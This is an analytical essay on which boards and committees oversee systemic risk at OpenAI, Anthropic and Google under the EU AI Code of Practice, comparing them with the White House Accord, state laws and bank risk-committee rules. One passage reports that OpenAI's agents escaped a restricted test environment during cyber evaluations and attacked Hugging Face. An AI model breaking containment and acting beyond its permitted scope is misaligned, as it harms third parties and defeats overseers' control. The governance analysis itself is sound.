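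A stock market listing would not by itself give new investors a say over directors. The company generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create shares that vote on directors, except for some uses of Class B shares. The committee's right to approve the company's safety decisions comes from a contract that OpenAI has not published. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that this right and the Foundation's powers would survive a listing.

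### What public benefit directors owe

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, and the statute gives their directors wide discretion in balancing profit against the public purpose. Directors meet their duty in balancing the two if they are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome and do not make a decision that no person of sound judgement would approve.

Directors owe no legal duty to the members of the public whom the company's purpose is meant to benefit. In a listed company, shareholders who sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An injured member of the public with no shares could not use this route. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation form allows directors to put public interests ahead of profit but does not make them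 directly accountable to other stakeholders. An Anthropic director could therefore vote to delay a model for safety reasons, or vote to release it, with little risk of liability either way.

On safety and security decisions, OpenAI's directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, so expected revenue is not a legitimate reason to accept a risk. This is the strongest rule on directors' motives at any of the main developers. But the shareholders who could sue usually gain from releases, so enforcement depends mostly on the Foundation and the attorneys general. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision, according to Not For Private Gain. If executives treat the launch date as a commercial matter, the rule may never be applied.

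### Is OpenAI's committee part of the management body?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public response to the Code, names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU and gives that company's board oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". Material changes to the framework go to both the Irish board and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can stop a release, but its only stated role in the EU arrangements is overseeing these changes. This document is only the public summary, and the version that the AI Office receives may give the committee a larger role.

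If OpenAI wanted to name the committee as its overseer, it could present it in either of two ways:

- **As a committee of the management body.** The Foundation's board is an organ under Delaware law and appoints the company's directors, much as a German supervisory board appoints managers. But it belongs to a different legal entity from the provider. It also has to approve only certain actions by the company, such as a sale of material assets, and does not run the business.
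- **As a "suitable independent body".** The committee's task of reviewing safety "processes and practices" closely matches the oversight role. The doubt is whether the committee is independent enough, because some of its members also sit on the company's board.

The Code's second option is the better fit. A committee of the company's own board would fit the first option more easily, but the attorneys general insisted that the committee stay with the nonprofit, outside the company's control. This arrangement is safer but harder to place under the Code.

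If the committee were treated as an independent body, it would have to meet a test of independence. The Code sets no such test for a committee of the management body, so OpenAI could find it easier to defend a committee made up of company directors than one with several outsiders.

If the committee is an independent body, the company's management body must still oversee the money, staff and computing power that its safety teams receive. The California memorandum lets the Foundation's board settle disputes about the support the Foundation needs, which could include analysts for the committee, but it does not clearly give the Foundation the final say over the budget of the company's safety teams.

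### When the same people sit on both boards

By September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and nine of them also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's other members were therefore all directors of the company they oversaw.

OpenAI defends the shared membership as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards learn about a new model when the company starts planning it, while a separate committee might hear about it just before launch. They must also consider only the mission on safety questions, so they formally have no conflicting duties there. *Built to benefit everyone*, a statement from OpenAI, claims that the new structure has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

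But the overlap makes the Foundation less likely to restrain the company. Directors who approved a launch plan for the company may later have to decide, as committee members, whether the launch is safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. According to Transformer, the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, who is also a director.

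Business ties add to the concern. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial links to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. None of this shows that a director made a bad safety decision. The memorandum requires yearly training for directors who serve on both boards, but training cannot remove a conflict of interest.

OpenAI has since made the committee more independent. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

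Christiano's appointment gives the Foundation the second separate director that Delaware asked for. California's wording is slightly different. It refers to "at least one current" director of the Foundation in addition to the chair, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. But a new director with no recent ties to the company's board is probably a better safeguard than an existing one who gives up a seat on it, so California has little reason to object.

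### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other releases and that it had met no resistance. His testimony answers part of Weissman's earlier criticism. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or over which risks. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respected the committee, or because the delays mattered little to them.

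A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's software agents broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server, then resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI learned about a week after the attack that its own models were behind it.

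Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about these warnings. Its right to halt a release would not have helped, because the models were still in testing. The committee could have required tighter controls on the tests if it had known in time. But Kolter's right to information covers what the company's directors receive, so if executives do not tell those directors about a warning sign, he has no stated right to hear about it.

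OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee's role.

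OpenAI also slowed down several times in 2026. In August it paused some training and testing of its Astra models because they might have critical cyber capabilities, and in September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. No public account appears to show that the committee asked for either step. It may have asked privately, or executives may have acted first, so these pauses are not evidence that the committee works.

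### How Anthropic's Trust chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no owners. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, meaning that its trustees manage it to serve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trust has five voting trustees. At first it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and the number it could elect grew in stages, with time and fundraising, to a majority.

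Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove most of the directors but gives it no share of the profits. The founders' company has 50.1% of the general votes but cannot use them to elect or remove the directors the Trust elects. Those directors are better protected than Meta's, although founders control a majority of the general votes at both companies.

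A trust that can elect a majority of the board can lose this advantage by leaving a seat empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that in early October one of the Trust's four seats was vacant. The board's other three seats belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the president, Daniela Amodei, and an investors' representative. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the Trust's three directors would have lost a vote against the other three. These were the rules before the listing, when Anthropic planned to change its certificate of incorporation again.

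### Who can overrule the Trust?

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued early on that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The Trust's agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check the conditions under which stockholders could do this.

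According to loops, by October 2026 the certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's shares into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. The author concluded that any mechanism for dissolving the Trust must be in the unpublished agreement.

The share sale changed the balance of control. Anthropic created Class E shares for employees, which vote only on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote in the founders' company, so four of the seven can decide how it uses its 50.1%.

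Some way to overrule the Trust seems reasonable, because loops notes that trustees choose their own successors and nobody else could correct them if they acted badly. The difficulty is who should hold that power. Outside investors cannot remove the safeguard on their own, which protects it from people who only want higher returns. But the founders include the chief executive, whose decisions the Trust's directors oversee, and employees have an interest in the company's growth. Employees can also side with a chief executive against a board, as they did in the staff revolt at OpenAI.

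The Trust's position would improve if the founders left. According to thezvi, the founders' special share eventually expires, along with the employees' votes. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), citing the filing, reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. If the Trust's own shares passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but these provisions leave directors so much discretion that they would be a poor substitute for an active trust.

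### Choosing overseers and overseeing

The Trust mostly chooses the people who oversee systemic risk rather than overseeing it itself. Anthropic says the Trust's role is to select directors and advise the board and the company's leaders. The Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, The Standard reports. The Trust elected both. This committee fits the Code's first arrangement, so Anthropic does not need to present the Trust as an independent body. The Trust strengthens the arrangement from outside because the founders cannot vote the two members out.

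The committee is weaker in size and expertise. Its two members both have other demands on their time, and neither is known for technical work on AI. The Trust could elect a director who knows more about AI, but thezvi thinks the Trust resembles "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic also uses its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee. This gives her a say in how the board organises itself, although she cannot choose the Trust's directors.

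If the Trust disagreed with a release, it could advise against it or replace directors, and the new directors could then instruct the chief executive. Replacing directors is slow, and trustees might hesitate to do it over one model, whereas OpenAI's committee can order a halt itself. However, Anthropic's trustees are separate from the board they check, while most of OpenAI's Foundation directors also sit on the company's board.

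The Trust's access to information limits what it can do. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, it receives advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. It also reportedly gets regular safety briefings. But advance notice helps only if the trustees understand the model and have time to object, and unlike members of a board committee, they are not present when directors question the company's scientists.

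### The rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models become more capable. Under earlier versions, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The trustees could object, but the board did not need their consent.

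Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Trust might have been expected to question such a change, because the old pledge would have put the company at the greatest disadvantage in a close race.

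Supporters of the change can reasonably argue that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would move ahead, and trustees with no financial interest could have accepted that argument. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* supports a more critical view of the change, since a commitment gave way as commercial pressure grew. The public record does not seem to show what the trustees advised or whether any of them objected, so it is unclear whether they agreed with the change or had too little power to stop it.

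The new policy relies more on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models. The Trust can reportedly request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. This would bring it closer to overseeing risk itself, because trustees could get a second opinion independent of the managers who built the model. The board would still decide whether to act on the findings.

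## Which board is responsible when the developer belongs to a larger group?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a single operating company that builds their models, whoever controls that company. Google's models come from a group of many companies, each with its own directors. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the models, is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, and a subsidiary in Dublin supplies Google's services in Europe. The Code places oversight with the Signatory's management body, so which board is responsible depends first on which company is the provider.

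### Which company in a group is the provider?

Article 3(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a provider by who develops a model and whose name it carries, but does not mention corporate groups. In a large group, one company may train the model, another may own the trademark and a third may sign the contracts with European customers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of who counts as a model's provider. If company B develops a model on behalf of company A, and A places it on the market, A is the provider. If a consortium has a model developed, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider. None of the examples involves a parent and its subsidiary, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment.

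A group could use the first example to argue that its Irish sales company is the provider, because the laboratory develops models on its behalf. That argument is a little artificial, since the laboratory normally works to the parent's plans and the sales company is told which model to sell. The consortium example suggests that the provider is the parent, because it coordinates everyone. The AI Office would probably accept the Irish company as the provider, because it supplies the model in the EU and European regulators can easily reach it.

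But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large training run, and the provider must assess and reduce systemic risk from then on. The provider may also have to notify the Commission before training ends, if it can foresee that the model will pass the Act's computing threshold. If a sales company in Dublin were the provider, it would therefore be responsible for a model still training in an American data centre, and would know only what its sister companies told it.

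A group can avoid this by making the American company the provider. Article 54 then requires that company to appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU before placing the model on the market. The representative, which could be the same Irish subsidiary, acts under a written mandate from the provider. The table shows how the choice of provider affects the Irish company.

| | Irish company is the provider | American company is the provider and the Irish company represents it |
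|---|---|---|
| Whose management body the Code refers to | The Irish company's | The American company's |
| What the Irish company must do | Meet all the provider's obligations | Check that the provider has met them, keep the documents for 10 years and cooperate with the AI Office |
| What it must do if the rules are being broken | Put the breach right | End the mandate and tell the AI Office immediately |

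The duty to end the mandate is unusual inside a group, because a subsidiary would have to report its own parent to a regulator, and its directors might well hesitate. Still, the Code places no similar duty on the board of a subsidiary that is itself the provider, so a group that moves the provider role to an Irish subsidiary removes one possible source of warnings.

### Does a parent's signature cover its subsidiaries?

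The European Commission lists Signatories mostly by brand name, including "Google", "Microsoft" and "Amazon". Alphabet and Google DeepMind are not on the list. In its published answers about signing, the Commission refers only to "the provider" and does not mention parents or subsidiaries.

A parent's signature probably does not cover its subsidiaries automatically. They are separate legal persons, and owning all of a company's shares does not by itself allow the owner to make promises on the company's behalf. The parent can easily solve this by having the subsidiary authorise the signature. Without that authorisation, if the subsidiary turned out to be the provider, the parent would have promised to manage the risks of models that, in law, another company provides.

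This gap is unlikely to help a group escape the Code, because a company that argued that the wrong entity had signed would lose the benefit of signing. The main problem is that "Google" is a brand with no directors, so the public cannot tell from the name whose management body has accepted the duty.

A subsidiary's signature does not bind its parent either. xAI signed in its own name before SpaceX bought it, and SpaceX is not a Signatory. Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed separately, so if their merger goes through, one group will contain two Signatories. Each could have its own overseer, or both could name the same committee in Canada.

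### Google DeepMind, Google and Alphabet

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own research team, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google is a Delaware company that belongs to Alphabet through an intermediate holding company. Alphabet is the only one of these companies listed on a stock exchange, so only its board has to meet the exchange's independence rules.

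Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, announced that Google would sign the Code, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of each model's training content, using a template from the AI Office. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists a different company, Google Ireland Limited, as the provider. The space for an authorised representative is blank, as it should be if the provider is already in the EU. Google also lists Google Ireland Limited as the provider of its Gemma 4 models.

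These summaries concern training data rather than systemic risk, but the Act uses one definition of "provider" for both. If Google has identified the provider correctly, Google Ireland also holds the Article 55 duties for any of these models that have systemic risk. Gemini 3 Pro almost certainly does, since the Code's drafters gave the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. On a strict reading, the board of Google Ireland is then the management body in the Code.

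That reading does not match how the group works. The table shows who in the group would most naturally hold each of the Code's four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Most natural holder | Where in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of outside directors | Alphabet |
| Ownership | Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, and its research heads | Google DeepMind |
| Support and monitoring | Safety executives | Google DeepMind |
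| Assurance | Internal audit | Alphabet |

None of the people who hold these responsibilities is in the Irish company. The Code requires a Signatory to spread the responsibilities across the levels of "the organisation", so the arrangement complies only if that term means the whole group. The drafters did not define it. A broad meaning seems right, because otherwise a group could exclude the people who build a model by choosing a distant subsidiary as the provider. But a broad meaning is hard to reconcile with a definition of "management body" that refers to a corporate organ under national law, since a group has no such organ of its own.

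### The laboratory's safety councils

Google DeepMind has two internal safety councils. In April 2025, its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and releases against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very capable future systems.

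Under the laboratory's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model triggers a response plan when it reaches an alert threshold, a warning level set below a dangerous capability. A body such as one of these councils or a Google compliance council reviews the plan. The reviewers are therefore likely to understand the test results, unlike most outside directors.

The councils would still be a poor choice as the Code's "suitable independent body", because their leaders are executives of the laboratory and so are not independent of the people whose decisions they would oversee. The councils' work is closer to the Code's support and monitoring role, but the Code bars an executive who is also responsible for research or product development from that role. A chief scientist who leads a safety council might be barred, depending on what else the job includes.

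When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never made the members public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a legal structure with more autonomy, partly because its founders thought that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing to it. The Code would have allowed an independent council of this kind, but it gives a laboratory no way to obtain one from an unwilling parent.

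### The Alphabet committee and the 2025 settlement

For years, Alphabet's board assigned oversight of risk to its audit and compliance committee. The committee's charter covered the company's major risks, including data security, competition law and human rights. It was broad enough to include systemic risk from AI, though it did not mention it. In 2024 the investor Trillium Asset Management proposed adding AI oversight to the charter explicitly. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed.

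A lawsuit about something else had more effect. Shareholders led by two Michigan pension funds had sued Alphabet's leaders on the company's behalf, alleging that they had exposed it to antitrust liability in search, advertising and apps. In May 2025, Alphabet agreed to a settlement, subject to court approval, under which Google would spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. The defendants denied wrongdoing. The settlement provided for three new bodies:

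- a board committee that deals only with risk and compliance, which would take this work from the audit and compliance committee;
- a committee of senior vice presidents that deals with regulatory matters and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive;
- a committee of product managers and compliance specialists.

Alphabet has to keep these reforms for at least four years. The new board committee closely matches the Code's example of a "risk committee", and its members should have more time for systemic risk because they have no accounts to review. Article 55 of the AI Act is a legal obligation, so it belongs on their agenda. But the committee resulted from an antitrust dispute, and its members may think about AI mainly in terms of the fines and lawsuits it could bring. A model can help someone make a weapon even when Alphabet has broken no rule that a compliance specialist would recognise.

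Alphabet's two founders, with their majority of the votes, could together replace every member of the committee.

### Should the duty sit with the subsidiary or the parent?

Suppose testers at a London laboratory find, three weeks before a launch, that a new model can carry out much of a complex cyberattack on its own. The laboratory belongs to an American parent, and an Irish subsidiary is the model's provider. The response depends on which board oversees the risk.

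The usual argument for making a subsidiary's board responsible is that it is closer to the work. That would be true of the company that runs the laboratory, but much less true of a sales company in Dublin, whose directors are closer to European customers and regulators. The Irish directors' one real power is to refuse to supply the model in the EU. They could not stop the parent from releasing it in the United States, where an attacker could use it against a European hospital.

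The directors of a subsidiary like this are usually the parent's own managers, lawyers and finance staff. Irish law requires them to act in good faith in the interests of their company, but allows them to consider the wishes of the shareholder who appointed them. A director could therefore lawfully refuse a launch that would put the company in breach of the AI Act. But that director may have a manager in California who decides their pay and promotion, which would make it hard to refuse.

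Under the Code, a group could meet the listed arrangement for oversight by putting three of its employees on a committee of the Irish board, as long as none of them acted as an executive there.

The parent's directors can delay the launch everywhere, dismiss the chief executive, and give the safety team more computing power, which the Irish company does not own. If the parent is listed, many of its directors come from outside the company. Alphabet's board would therefore be better placed than Google Ireland's to refuse something that management wanted.

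Alphabet's board has limited attention to give the laboratory, because the same directors oversee search, advertising, YouTube, cloud computing and driverless cars, as well as several antitrust cases. News of the failed test would also have to pass through the laboratory's leaders, Google's management and Alphabet's management, each of whom could reasonably decide that the problem was already being handled. The directors might receive only a sentence about "enhanced safeguards" two months later.

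There is also a legal gap if the Irish company is the provider, because its parent's board is not part of its management body in the ordinary sense. The group could present the parent's committee as a "suitable independent body", as OpenAI could with its Foundation's committee. The committee would be independent of the Irish company's executives, but whether it is independent of the people running the research depends on the parent's board, which at many companies includes the chief executive.

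The parent and the subsidiary could split responsibility. The parent's committee would oversee model testing and release decisions, while the subsidiary's board would check that the group had met its European obligations. This seems the best fit because each board would do what it has the knowledge and power to do. OpenAI already divides the work similarly between its Irish board and the Foundation's committee.

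EU banking law has for years applied governance rules both to each bank and to the group as a whole. The parent's board is responsible for the group's arrangements. A subsidiary bank's board must still make sure that group decisions do not put its own bank in breach of the law, and its directors cannot defend themselves simply by saying that the parent made the decision.

A split needs a rule about information, because otherwise each board can assume that the other is dealing with the problem. In the example, a workable rule would cover at least four things:

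1. which findings the laboratory must report, such as any result above an alert threshold;
2. how quickly they must reach both boards, without waiting for the next meeting;
3. who sends them, ideally a risk executive who does not need the research head's permission;
4. what the parent must do if the Irish board objects, for instance reply in writing before the launch.

The Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach runs from when the Signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If an engineer in London knows on Monday and the Irish company hears on Friday, the group could argue that the five days began on Friday. The Code does not settle whose knowledge counts in a group, though the AI Office would be right to resist that argument. A rule that sends every finding of a model's involvement to both boards on the same day would make the argument pointless.

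A split arrangement is weak because the parent can change the rule at any time. The presumption of fulfilment does not depend on such a rule, so a group could name two committees, keep them poorly informed and still appear to have more oversight than a company with one committee.

### What happened when Irish subsidiaries took on similar duties?

The Digital Services Act is the nearest precedent. Under that law, Google Ireland is the provider of Google Search and YouTube, and Meta Platforms Ireland is the provider of Facebook and Instagram. Article 41, which requires an independent head of compliance, therefore applies to the Irish companies' management bodies, although teams in California make most of the important product decisions. Google Ireland also published Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025).

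Under the platform rules, "systemic risk" covers harms such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, whereas the Code is concerned with model capabilities. The two regimes overlap when a company builds a model into its search engine. The AI Act's recitals state that the company should then be presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act obligations, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the platform rules do not cover. A group could reasonably conclude that one Irish board should handle both regimes. This would be convenient for disinformation in search results but less sensible for biological weapons, because the board would have to judge evidence unlike anything it sees under the platform rules.

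The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation, including those in Article 41. The platform must publish the audit report and its response to any recommendations. The accounting firm EY carried out the first audits of Google's and Meta's services, and the companies published the reports in late 2024.

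An auditor can check from documents whether the company has followed Article 41's rules on reporting lines, yearly reviews and dismissal. Documents are much less useful for showing whether Irish directors could have refused a decision made in California, because the minutes look the same whether a board always agrees with its parent or has no choice. The audit also covers the provider, so it need not examine what a committee of Alphabet's board knew. A positive opinion on Article 41 is therefore good evidence of a proper reporting line but weak evidence of the Irish board's influence.

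The Code has no equivalent of these published audits and calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". If a group has an unusual arrangement, outsiders may therefore never learn which company's directors oversee systemic risk.

A French privacy case shows that a regulator can look past a group's formal structure to see which company makes the decisions. In January 2019, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google LLC €50 million over how it obtained users' consent. Google argued that the Irish regulator should have handled the case because its European headquarters were in Dublin. CNIL found that, when the complaints arrived, the Irish company had no power to decide how Google used the data. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020. Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data the day after CNIL announced the fine.

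CNIL's reasoning does not transfer directly because the AI Act defines a provider differently, and a company can "have a model developed" without controlling every decision about it. The case is still a warning to a group that places the Code's duty on a subsidiary's board for convenience. If the AI Office asked for the board's minutes and found that the directors had only received finished decisions, it could conclude that the arrangement was not "appropriate for the systemic risks", and the group would lose the presumption.

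### Fines and the group's turnover

The choice of board probably matters less for fines. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If only the subsidiary's sales counted, a group could lower the maximum by choosing a small company as the provider.

EU competition law closes this kind of gap by treating a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one "undertaking". If a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the courts presume that it controls the subsidiary's conduct. In *ILVA* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice applied this concept to privacy fines, so the maximum fine depends on the whole undertaking's turnover.

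The AI Act is slightly less clear, because its general article on penalties refers to an "undertaking" but its article on general-purpose models refers to the turnover of "providers". The courts have not yet decided whether this difference matters. They would probably count the group's turnover, because the AI Act requires fines to be effective and dissuasive, and they would not be if a company could lower the cap by reorganising.

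Alphabet's 2024 revenue was about $350 billion, so a maximum fine of 3% would be about $10.5 billion. For a subsidiary with sales of €60 billion, the maximum would be €1.8 billion, and for one with sales of €500 million or less it would be the fixed €15 million. If the maximum is based on group revenue, Alphabet's directors have a strong financial reason to ask what the Irish company knows and to make sure its board has enough information to do its job, even if that board is the official overseer.

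## Would a differently worded duty fit better?

The Code's wording leaves a group or a founder much choice over who counts as the overseer. American officials and lawmakers have since worded governance duties differently for many of the same developers. The White House asked for a board committee, while California asked companies to publish their own arrangements. An older American rule for banks specifies who may chair a risk committee.

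### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and have an outside auditor assess them. It is also to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and to make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

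On paper, the Accord's duty is stricter than the Code's in two ways. The Accord lists who reports to the committee, whereas the Code lets the company judge what information is appropriate. The Accord also requires the committee to make sure that problems get fixed. Under the Code, a committee that only oversees "processes and measures" could do its job while a particular fault stayed open for months.

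But the Accord does not define "independent" or set conditions on who chooses the members, who can remove them or what they must know. It carries no legal weight and states only that companies "should" adopt the controls (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Mark Zuckerberg started thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. A pledge without conditions on appointment suits a founder who elects his own board, although a one-page text would probably have left out such conditions anyway.

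The word "board" is clear for only some of the companies that signed.

| Company | Who signed | Which board the clause would naturally reach | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet | Alphabet's, because Google is a limited liability company and needs no board under Delaware law | Good, if Alphabet accepts the pledge as its own |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's | Good in form, but Zuckerberg elects the committee's members |
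| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Nvidia's | Good, as no shareholder controls the company |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Anthropic's | Good, as it already has a safety and risk committee |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president | The operating company's or the Foundation's | Unclear |
| xAI | Elon Musk | SpaceX's | Good in form, but Musk elects the committee's members |

OpenAI is the hardest case. When it made its Safety and Security Committee independent in 2024, the committee reported to the board of directors, according to The Decoder, and the relevant board was the nonprofit's. The committee now belongs to the Foundation, while Brockman is president of the operating company. If the duty is read literally, OpenAI should therefore use a committee of the operating company's board, such as its audit and risk committee. But the attorneys general gave the power to halt releases to the Foundation's committee,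 so the literal reading would favour a committee without that stated power.

For xAI, the White House seems to have settled the question sensibly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House statement on a 3 December meeting includes SpaceX, xAI's listed parent, among the signatories. According to the same statement, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord.

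The order of those dates is a problem for any company that has no suitable committee yet, because management would choose the auditor before the committee first met. American audit committee rules avoid this by having the committee hire the auditor.

The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon are the two main developers with scattered shareholders, where a plainly worded committee duty would probably work best.

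### What the state laws ask

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a yearly framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) paraphrase, the framework must describe how developers "institute internal governance practices" to ensure they carry out the rest of it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as documenting governance structures, and notes that developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets and security. The law does not name a board, a committee or an officer. A developer could meet this requirement by making one manager responsible for all of it, publishing that arrangement and keeping to it.

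SB 53 does involve directors in another way, by requiring large developers to let employees who work on risk report dangers anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Any officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This right to see reports is narrow, but it gives outside directors a source of information that the chief executive does not write. The Code has no equivalent.

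California's SB 53 also differs from the EU rules in covering the developer that trains a model rather than the provider that places it on the market, so it would not cover a sales subsidiary in Dublin. Its framework duty applies only if the developer and its affiliates have yearly revenue above $500 million, so a heavily funded laboratory with almost no sales is exempt.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. That would have given the regulator someone to contact, but senior staff answer to the chief executive and cannot substitute for someone who oversees the chief executive. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).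 An audit can reveal that nobody is in charge of a risk, but requiring audits does not by itself put anyone in charge.

### The Federal Reserve's rule for bank risk committees

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY is far more specific. It puts the Dodd-Frank Act's requirement for risk committees into effect, and now covers banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the committee must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including of its decisions. At least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chair must be a director who:

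- has not worked for the bank in the past three years;
- is not a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time;
- counts as independent under the rules for listed companies.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the committee at larger banks to report directly to the full board and to receive a report from the chief risk officer at least every quarter. The committee's only function must be overseeing risk, which would rule out a combined committee like the one Meta created in 2025. The chief risk officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

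The rule requires only the chair to pass the independence test, but lawyers still objected when the Federal Reserve proposed it. Mondaq's *The Fed Inserts Itself into Corporate Governance* described the regulator as placing itself above state corporate law and the stock exchanges' requirements. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* criticised the vague wording of the expertise condition and reported that few large banks had a director with this kind of experience.

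Foreign banks have a separate version. A bank with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets certifies each year that a committee of its global board "(or equivalent thereof)" oversees the risks of its American business, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The regulations let a foreign bank with a large American business place the committee on its global board or on the board of its American holding company. At least one member must be an outsider, but that person need not be the chair.

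This is close to what the Code needs, with the continents reversed. In both cases, the regulator and the parent company are on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and there is a choice between two boards. The foreign version drops the requirement for an independent chair to accommodate other countries' company law, but still requires an expert and an outsider. The committee must also cover the risks of the local business, so a bank cannot comply with a general committee that never considers the United States.

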